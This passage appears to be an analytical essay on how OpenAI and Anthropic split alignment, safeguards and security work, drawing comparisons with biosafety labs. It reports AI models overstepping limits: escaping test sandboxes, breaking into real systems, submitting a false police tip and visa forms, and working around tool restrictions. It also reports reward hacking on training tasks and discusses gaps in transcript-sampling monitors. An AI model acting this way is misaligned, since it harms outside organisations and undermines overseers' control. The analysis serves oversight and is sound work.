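Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends whether to release it. The group can ask for more tests or stronger protections, but it can't block a release or "filibuster". The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decision and can do so without the group.

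The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decisions. Safety staff therefore have to persuade either the chief executive or the board. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the advisory group and the Mission Advisory Council.

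Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models. The officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy and also approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, according to AI Productivity.

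Anthropic's board normally learns of the decision after the two have made it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose the board. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. The exception is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

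Neither company's framework gives the head of security, alignment or safeguards a veto, whereas the European laboratory agreement CWA 15793 gives the biorisk advisor the power to stop work.

### One threshold, several kinds of protection

Different people work on safeguards and security, but the companies' frameworks often require both at the same point. When a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must stop users from exploiting it and thieves from stealing it.

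A company needs both safeguards and security because strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster through a user and, independently, a 5% chance through theft. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. If better safeguards cut the risk from users to 1%, the total falls to about 6%, most of it from theft. Further work on safeguards could then lower the total by less than one percentage point, while better security that cut the risk of theft to 0.5% would lower it to about 1.5%.

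OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The requirements at that level vary with the danger.

| High capability in | Security controls | Protection against misuse | Protection against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before outside release | Not listed |
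| Cybersecurity | Yes | Before outside release | Before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Security is the only requirement in every row, and it applies during development because someone could steal a model before anyone outside the company has used it. Only the cybersecurity row has all three requirements, because a model that is good at hacking could break out of the systems meant to contain it. A separate provision calls for a report on misalignment when a model with any High capability can also carry out long, harmful tasks without human direction.

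Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Its earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels, each with one standard for deployment and another for security. It promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with company goals and recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't, because careless companies might overtake a careful one that paused.

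The recommendations still treat misuse and theft together. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wants its developer to show that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. Once AI can fully automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up, a developer would also have to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even malicious employees couldn't use them to cause one. Anthropic says the controls on employees should also restrain the chief executive.

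This is much stricter than Anthropic's position in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third safety level had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

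Anthropic used an argument about safeguards to decide how much security it needed, which is what a joint threshold should encourage. But the argument is incomplete, because a company can fix a jailbreak once it discovers it but can't recall a stolen copy of its model. The anthrax letters also show that the risk isn't necessarily small when few people have access.

### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

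OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in the summer of 2026. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level.

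This one finding led OpenAI to do more work on safeguards, security and alignment. It increased its testing of the safeguards. It tightened security with isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and limits on network access. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning for signs of misalignment wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. If a monitor detects something dangerous, it triggers a security response to review and interrupt the activity.

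The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August the company paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after an earlier incident, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its protections sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

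The earlier incident shows why these jobs are hard to keep apart. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The test was meant to measure what a malicious user could do, but the models attacked without one. Their behavior was an alignment failure, and their escape was a failure of OpenAI's security.

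The incident also points to a conflict between testing and safety. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of it. This gives a more accurate result but removes one layer of protection during the test, so safety depends more on alignment and the isolation of the test system. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

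OpenAI then used the same hacking benchmark to build an alignment test. It gave models very hard tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model tested without its production safeguards, tried to use those routes in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the setting was simulated, and OpenAI still put monitors on the released model in case its alignment failed.

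Some people also worked across team boundaries. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers dismissed in October, worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the researchers' letter. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the teams had a formal duty to cooperate or just relied on personal contacts.

### The European code

The European Union has encouraged companies to treat safety and security as one subject. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security" for the most capable models. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the chapter promises to write one framework covering both subjects and to report on both for each model. The code still lists safety and security measures as separate commitments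 and doesn't require one team to carry out both.

When AI companies now pair safety with security in their legal documents, they are partly following a rule they invented. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the EU rules and for laws in California and New York.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's public summary for the EU code and its framework under California law. It covers both subjects in separate chapters. The head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer can each propose changes, and the legal department oversees the revisions. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks.

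OpenAI therefore works under two frameworks with different definitions of severe harm. The governance framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk of 200 deaths would come under the first but not the second. The two frameworks overlap, like the reviews that virologists complained about, but the problem is milder because one company runs both processes and can use the same tests for each.

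Documents like the governance framework can also become outdated quickly. The framework gives a role to the head of preparedness, but less than three months after OpenAI published it, the press reported that the Preparedness team was gone. OpenAI denied this, naming Jain and the subjects her research leaders covered, but it did not name a head of preparedness.

### Where the two fields draw the line

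Biological laboratories mostly divide the work by intent, separating accidents from deliberate harm. OpenAI instead puts the people who influence how a model behaves in one organization and has a separate security chief look after the systems that hold the model. The safety teams therefore deal with both a user who tricks the model into writing malicious code and a model that deletes its tests by mistake. The security chief deals with a thief who copies the weights, even though the thief may want the same thing as the malicious user.

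The most likely reason is that tasks on the same side of this line need similar skills. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests much as they train it to follow instructions, and changing one behavior can affect the other. OpenAI's framework notes that some measures against malicious users also limit a misaligned model. Protecting the weights requires people who understand networks, encryption and background checks. Biological laboratories have no equivalent of the overlap between alignment and safeguards, because they cannot train a pathogen to resist misuse.

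OpenAI's safety organization still distinguishes threats by intent, analyzing malicious users and misaligned models separately and using different tests for each. People might test a filter by trying to defeat it, while an alignment test might check whether the model cheats when nobody has asked it to. The distinction is not strict, however. The framework's section on misaligned models also covers models that an adversary has subverted, since both might carry out an attack without a user asking for one.

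Anthropic's policy gives less support to the idea that AI companies divide behavior from infrastructure. It lists Alignment, Safeguards and Security as three separate subjects and does not place Safeguards closer to Alignment than to Security. As part of a goal that spans all three, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by insiders (whether people or AI systems), and training that departs from its published principles.

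Behavior and infrastructure are also becoming harder to separate as models do more work on their own. OpenAI's list of protections against a misaligned model includes restricting its internet access, limiting its passwords and running it in a sealed environment. A security engineer would use the same measures against a human intruder. On Astra, a monitor looks for misalignment and security responds.

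Any gaps at AI companies will probably be in different places from those in laboratories. A laboratory with separate offices for accidents and misuse might fail to follow up on a vial that goes missing for no known reason. An AI company is more likely to have trouble with an agent that breaks into somebody else's computer. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and such a break-in could plausibly fall under both. The governance framework doesn't specify which plan would take priority or who would decide.

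Misuse of a model by the company's own employees is also hard to assign to one team. Suppose an engineer who is allowed to use an unrestricted internal model asks it for help with a cyberattack. The safeguards team may be watching only the public product, and the security team may be looking for stolen weights or unauthorized logins, neither of which is involved here. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers write a usage policy for their own staff and use controls or monitoring to stop employees from getting around it.

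## Anthropic's unintended model actions and OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. It isn't clear whose job it was to prevent or notice some of the Claude models' actions, so there may have been a gap in responsibility at Anthropic. The OpenAI dispute may involve a conflict between keeping a company's secrets and telling outsiders about safety problems.

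### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

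Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the ones it had disclosed over the summer. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in tests by the same partner.

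The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

| Activity | Did the testers intend internet access? | What Claude did |
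|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests built by a partner | No | Gained access to real systems in four incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute hacking tests | Yes | Took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| Example tasks on random web pages | Yes | Sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police |
| Testing that reached a visa website | Apparently | Submitted 20 applications to the State Department |

### The police tip, from July to October

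On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model than Mythos 5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out a form indicating it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam and did not reach the police, who later found it in the website's records.

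Anthropic told the police about the bogus tip on October 7, 81 days after its model submitted it. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the cases came to light in a review that began in July, while the White House says Anthropic discovered them in late September. If the tip was among them, detection took a little over two months and notification another week or two. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that police complained that nobody had told them for months.

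In two of the laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015, the laboratories that received the wrong material noticed the mistake. The Philadelphia police had little chance of noticing, because the tip was among the spam and they had no reason to think an AI model had written it. Realistically, only Anthropic could have discovered what happened.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes how the company searched extensively over the summer through recent internal tests of unreleased models. It looked mainly for models that had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test system) and for sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly. Haiku 4.5 was outside that focus because it was already on the market and hadn't escaped from a sandbox.

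Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much larger search, which scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged and found no new case as severe as the four break-ins. A false tip is much less severe than a break-in, so this search could have passed over it even if its transcript was among those Claude reviewed.

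Routine monitoring was less thorough. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. If a monitor reviews a random 1% of transcripts (an invented figure), it has a 1% chance of seeing a single false tip. If a model submits 20 visa applications in 20 separate transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Reviewing 10% of transcripts raises those chances to 10% and 88%. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated behavior with fairly little review, but it's a poor way to find a single bad act.

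Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that an Anthropic model submitted real visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed them, and an official said the model had not hacked any of the department's systems. The August applications came after Anthropic's July 30 disclosure, so the first round of fixes to its hacking tests hadn't prevented problems elsewhere.

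### The remedies

Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. It is also changing its training to make this kind of behavior less likely.

The internet cutoff is blunt but sensible, since a model without internet access can't submit forms to real websites. But customers use Claude on the live web, and tests on imitation websites may miss some of what it does there. The cutoff also covers less than the October report did. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that the behavior occurred in internal use as well as in tests, while the cutoff applies to evaluations. For most of its staff's own use of agents, Anthropic relies partly on after-the-fact monitoring, which it expanded in August.

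In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", but did not say how it would punish companies that did not comply. Curi and colleagues point out that federal policy had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

A duty to report immediately would have saved at most a week or two in the Philadelphia case. Saving the other two months would have required better detection.

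The task force also wanted "immediate and full transparency" toward the public and the affected organizations. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. NIH's draft rules for laboratory accidents raise much the same problem. Secrecy is easy to justify when a server still has a flaw that someone else could exploit, but harder to justify for the false tip, because anyone can see that the police website accepts tips, and the police identified themselves anyway.

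### Alignment failure, security incident or testing accident?

The tip fits the definition of an alignment failure because Claude told the police something false without anyone wanting it to. Anthropic published its report under the heading "Alignment". According to Сизов, the company also acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as web search and computer use.

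It was barely a security incident, since the form was open to anybody and Claude didn't break into the website. Other cases in the same report fit that label better, because a server's owner would reasonably regard the use of a software flaw as an intrusion whether or not a human had ordered it. The task force described all the cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use", which is too broad to help anyone decide who should fix which problem.

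"Testing accident" is probably the most useful description for preventing a repeat. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes an AFP report on Claude's instructions, which ruled out destructive submissions, purchases, logins, new accounts and the entry of personal data. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, since it could waste a detective's time or raise a family's hopes. But a model told to act on random live web pages will sooner or later reach a form where a made-up entry could hurt somebody, and testers shouldn't rely on the model to recognize such forms.

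This doesn't excuse the model. The Associated Press story that Fortune carried describes another case, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. If Claude was instructed to stop before submitting, going ahead was a clearer alignment failure than the tip.

Anthropic has found a way to separate a model's faults from its testers' mistakes. The instructions in the partner's hacking tests had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access and that everything it saw was simulated. Researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The false instructions therefore can't fully explain its behavior.

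The company could test the tip in the same way, by giving Haiku 4.5 a copy of the police form and explicitly banning it from submitting forms. If the model complied, better instructions would probably have prevented the tip. If it submitted the form anyway, its training would be mainly at fault.

### Who was responsible?

In its August post, Anthropic attributed the earlier break-ins to a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

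According to the same post, Anthropic's internal security did not contribute to the July 30 incidents, because the partner's environment was at fault. The two statements are compatible if operational security includes checking a partner's setup. Before the incidents, the partner and Anthropic could each have assumed the other had checked the connection. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to check before every hacking test that the environment is sealed, and to run a monitor that can end the test.

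Some of the trouble may have started earlier, in training. Anthropic trains its models on many practice tasks, and a model can score well on some of them by cheating. Task owners build the tasks, automated monitors flag suspicious ones, and human reviewers decide what to do. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April, the company froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems, including cheating and broken setups, that led it to flag more than 10% of the tasks in use.

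To test the effect of training tasks that allow cheating, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Because the experiment concentrated the bad tasks, it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic considers them only a partial cause. But the experiment does suggest that a mistake by the people who build training tasks can cause a security problem for someone else months later.

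In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses. Before the summer, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched to safeguards and security. In August, Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners.

That is the closest thing in the record to an admission of a gap. Anthropic made it about the hacking tests, before the late-September discoveries, but the tip fits the same pattern. People hunting for dangerous new models that had escaped were unlikely to look at a released model doing an ordinary web task. Similarly, a biosafety office and a biosecurity office might each leave a missing vial for the other to handle.

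The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic has not blamed the incidents on how it divides its teams, and a merged team might have set the same priorities. The heading on the October report doesn't show who designed the July task, who was supposed to watch it, or who decided when to call the police.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI answered the letter the researchers published with a public statement and an internal memo.

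*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

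Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Chan reports no separate explanation for Wang's dismissal.

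These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told it something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI may also have enforced a clear rule more strictly against people whose work was inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know the rule's wording, what the researchers shared, whether METR already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

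OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing all that, including the researchers' privacy and the sensitivity of the material. But this leaves the public with only a general accusation and a partial defense. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, with each side holding to its position.

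### What staff can tell an outside evaluator

An evaluator such as METR can't check a company's account of an incident unless it sees details that the company would not give the public. A full description of how models broke out of a test environment, for example, could help an attacker and might expose weaknesses at Hugging Face as well as at OpenAI. But if the company alone decides what METR sees, METR learns only what the company wants it to know.

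Balesni's care in removing details shows that he saw the problem, but not that he removed the right details. A security engineer might spot a clue for attackers in a sentence that a safety researcher thought harmless, while the researcher might know that METR couldn't reach a sound conclusion without that sentence.

Anthropic addressed part of this problem by signing an agreement that lets its staff share confidential information with METR. It did so while preparing transcripts for METR's review of Anthropic's incidents. Staff still have to use judgment about what to share, but they can cite the agreement if a manager later objects. The dispute over Korbak may depend on whether he had that kind of permission.

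The three researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at the company. As with Thomas Butler's prosecution, colleagues could become more cautious even if the accusation is entirely true. They know that people who dealt with METR lost their jobs. But unless OpenAI has told them more than it told the public, they don't know exactly what those people did wrong, so the safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

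So far the only evidence for such an effect is testimony from three people in a dispute with their former employer. The effect would be hard to measure from outside, because METR wouldn't necessarily know what OpenAI's staff had decided not to mention.

The dismissals came about three months after OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research leader. In Chan's account, neither side blames the dismissals on that change. A dispute over confidential information could have arisen under almost any reporting structure, because someone would still have had to decide what METR could see.

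## The case for merged, separate and linked AI teams

There seems to be no study comparing AI companies that merge alignment, safeguards and security with companies that keep them separate. The argument rests mostly on what each kind of work needs, and partly on a few accounts from people who do it. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 set out the main positions, though none includes an organization chart.

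### Three positions

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, but want companies to manage both within one framework. Developers, safety engineers, security experts, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists would work in the same teams from the start of a design. Companies would integrate their incident response and monitor for accidents and attacks together. They argue that strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, just as a strong vault is no use on a bad foundation. They don't explicitly ask for a single department, but a company that took their advice as far as possible would have one.

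In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security. They would give each structure its own methods for finding, ranking and fixing problems. Both would report to one risk management function, because they expect fully separate management to miss risks and coordinate badly.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) discusses goals more than teams. In the paper, safety mostly means protecting the world from the system, and security means protecting the system from attackers. It argues that anyone who manages AI risk should state both goals explicitly, because treating them as one can leave either "on the back burner". A company could do this with one team or several. Linked teams would suit the advice well, since each would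 keep its own goal and have a duty to consult the other.

As evidence that security is neglected, Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. This is weak evidence, because developers may test attacks under the heading of safety. Their example from medical devices is better. Federal rules already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but the FDA still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. In the Select Agent Program, safety was the neglected goal.

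### Average cases and worst cases

Suppose a fault makes a model reveal private data in response to one ordinary request in a million. A safety engineer might reasonably give it low priority. A security engineer would ask whether an attacker could find that request and send it deliberately, triggering the fault every time.

Qi and colleagues express the difference between safety and security mathematically. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*) be the harm a model with settings *θ* does when it receives input *x*. Safety researchers usually look for the *θ* that minimizes the average of *L* over the inputs the model is likely to receive, while security researchers look for the *θ* that minimizes the largest *L* an attacker can cause by choosing *x*.

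A merged team that ranked every problem by average harm would neglect attacks. If it considered only the worst case, it might reject a cheap filter that a determined attacker could bypass, even though it would prevent many accidents. The team would need to measure both average and worst-case harm and keep the two scores separate.

AI safety and AI security teams also hire different people. Sidhpurwala and colleagues associate safety with computer science, philosophy and cognitive science, and security with cryptography, networks and control over who can log in. Few people are good at all of these, which is a reason to give specialists managers who can judge their work.

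But safeguards and alignment teams both need some people who think like attackers, so it would be hard to divide teams strictly by expertise. OpenAI's safeguards staff, who belong to its safety organization, have to think about users who are trying to defeat the filters. Alignment researchers have to consider whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

### Independence

Separating safety from security doesn't make either team independent. Both could report to the same executive, who may badly want to release a model.

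*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It borrows a more useful distinction from a 1983 National Research Council report that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. The council distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how large a risk is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. If the two aren't kept distinct, people who want to go ahead may let that desire influence the estimate. The council did not recommend completely separate staffs, because they might stop talking to each other.

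The 2025 proposal goes further and would create a team whose only job is to estimate the project's risks. This team would often share information with the safety and compliance teams, for example at weekly meetings. Weekly meetings are frequent enough for forecasting next year's risks, but not for responding to an incident in progress.

A company could apply this idea whether or not it merged safety with security. Anthropic (2025) did something similar for a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. It asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, the outside evaluator, to review the report, and included both reviews. The internal reviewers still depended on Anthropic for their jobs, but readers could see what they thought.

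### Speed

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also argue for separate structures because security and safety problems differ in timing. A security flaw is present from the day the code is written, and a company must fix it quickly once it is found. A safety problem may develop over years, as society's expectations change. This account of safety fits a chatbot whose answers gradually come to seem biased, but not an agent that can do immediate harm, such as deleting a database.

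In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that companies should be able to respond to a misbehaving agent within minutes. He cites a survey in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. The article also promotes Anthropic's products, but the point about speed doesn't depend on them.

A merged team has an advantage here because nobody has to hand the case over. Linked teams can come close if they receive the same alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. Members of its Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts, which averaged about seven a day, few enough for two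 teams to look at each one. But the monitor raised these alerts after the agents had acted, so even an instant review would have been too late to prevent the action.

### Secrets and budgets

Merging safety and security teams can make safety work more secretive. Qi and colleagues recall that when the United States considered helping other countries protect their nuclear facilities, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because sharing the latter could expose its own weaknesses. Similarly, an AI company might publish how a model cheated on a test but withhold the software flaw the model exploited. A single department handling both might find it simpler to withhold everything.

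Separate departments might withhold facts from each other that both need. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a partial remedy. The company showed the passages it had removed from the public version to its Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It would ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. People who know the research can then challenge an unnecessary cut without joining the security team.

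The head of a merged department can quickly move people and money to whichever risk looks most urgent, but can also underfund the other without anyone outside the department noticing. Separate budgets make that neglect easier to notice, but they also make it harder to move resources to correct it.

Anthropic's security drive in the spring of 2026 suggests that safety and security don't mainly compete. According to Anthropic, the staff it moved to security and safeguards came from product engineering and model training, and product teams paused most new features until they had met strict criteria. Only the company's leaders could have ordered this, and they could have done so whether the safety and security teams were merged, separate or linked.

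### Hypothetical: a model uses somebody else's password

Suppose an engineer at an AI company leaves an agent to fix some software overnight. The agent finds another employee's password in an old file and uses it to open a customer database. Nobody gave it that password. A monitor reading the agent's transcript flags the login.

The agent may have been trying to get around an obstacle, which would be an alignment failure. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file that the agent read, or the engineer may have told it to open the database. Nobody knows which at 2 a.m., but in every case the company first has to stop the agent, cancel the password and save the records. It needs to know the cause only when it decides whether to retrain the model, look for an intruder or question the engineer.

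The table gives one plausible version of each design.

| | Merged team | Separate teams | Linked teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the flag? | One duty officer | The alignment team, which runs the monitor | Duty officers in both teams |
| Who decides what to do? | The head of the department | Each team, for its own systems | Security leads the first response and alignment investigates the model; a named executive settles disputes |
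| Who can stop the work? | The duty officer | Alignment can stop the agent; security can cancel the password | Either duty officer can do both |
| Where could the case be lost? | In a hasty diagnosis | Between the two teams | After the first response, if each team leaves the rest to the other |

The merged team would probably act fastest, but its follow-up the next morning could suffer if most of its staff came from one field. If most came from alignment, they might recognize a familiar kind of overeagerness and not look for planted instructions. If most came from security, they might replace the password but forget to tell the people who train the model, and the next version might then do the same thing.

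Separate teams each have half the evidence. The alignment team has the transcript but may not know how sensitive the database is. The security team can see a login with a valid password at a strange hour, which may not look alarming. If the alignment team sends a message that nobody reads until Monday, the password keeps working all weekend. The shared risk function that Sidhpurwala and colleagues want would probably connect the two records eventually, but it would need staff on duty at night to do so in time.

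Linked teams avoid this only if the flag reaches both of them automatically. An occasional link, like Britain's joint laboratory inspections, depends on somebody first seeing the need for it. An AI company can avoid relying on that by copying every serious flag to both teams. It can also require both to sign off before anyone closes the case, so that neither assumes from the other's silence that the investigation is finished.

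The link also needs limits. The engineer shouldn't be the first person to receive the alert, because the engineer is a possible suspect. Alignment researchers need the transcript, but probably not the customers' data. The teams may also disagree, as safety and security staff sometimes do in a laboratory. Security might want to wipe the machine immediately, while alignment wants to preserve it for study. The company should decide in advance which executive will settle such disputes.

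Double review also takes staff time. If each alert took half an hour from one person in each team, seven alerts a day would take seven hours. If the company ran ten times as many agents and alerts rose in proportion, the total would be 70 hours a day. Managers would be tempted to divide the alerts, which would bring back the gap between the teams.

Stopping one agent disrupts little work, but if every copy of the model might behave the same way, somebody has to decide whether to pause them all. A full pause could interrupt work across the company, and the decision would probably go to a senior executive under all three designs.

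### Earlier attempts to learn from laboratories

Anthropic loosely modeled its original AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels, borrowing the idea that precautions should become stricter as the danger grows.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *Catching bugs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They studied the Select Agent Program and concluded that it seemed to have done some good. Their main evidence was that the program had suspended or revoked a handful of registrations. They also interviewed three former CDC officials who had worked with the program as inspectors.

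The suspensions show that inspectors found serious violations, but not how many accidents or thefts the program prevented. Former inspectors may also be biased in favor of inspection. The paper acknowledges that some of its lessons for AI don't rest on evidence from the program.

The program requires a license for research, before anyone has a product to sell, because handling a dangerous pathogen is itself a risk. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought regulators could treat the most dangerous AI models the same way, and that lesson has held up well. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during testing, so rules that applied only to released products would have taken effect too late.

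They also warn against relying on lists, and prefer Canada's combination of a list with a risk assessment for each research laboratory. The Select Agent Program covers pathogens already known to be dangerous, and deals poorly with ones that somebody might engineer. A senior official at a regulated laboratory told them that CDC was wary of risk assessment partly because of liability. If an accident happened under a checklist, CDC could say the laboratory should have followed it, but an inspector who had judged the risk personally might share the blame. This is one person's impression, but staff at an AI company could have the same motive for checking only a list of known misbehavior.

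A public test for a dangerous ability can help someone train a model to have more of it. Neither alignment researchers nor security staff should decide alone whether to publish such a test, because the researchers may want others to be able to check their results, while security staff may want to keep the test private.

*Catching bugs* is about how governments should regulate AI, though, and gives little guidance on how a company should arrange its own teams.

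### Where the laboratory comparison breaks down

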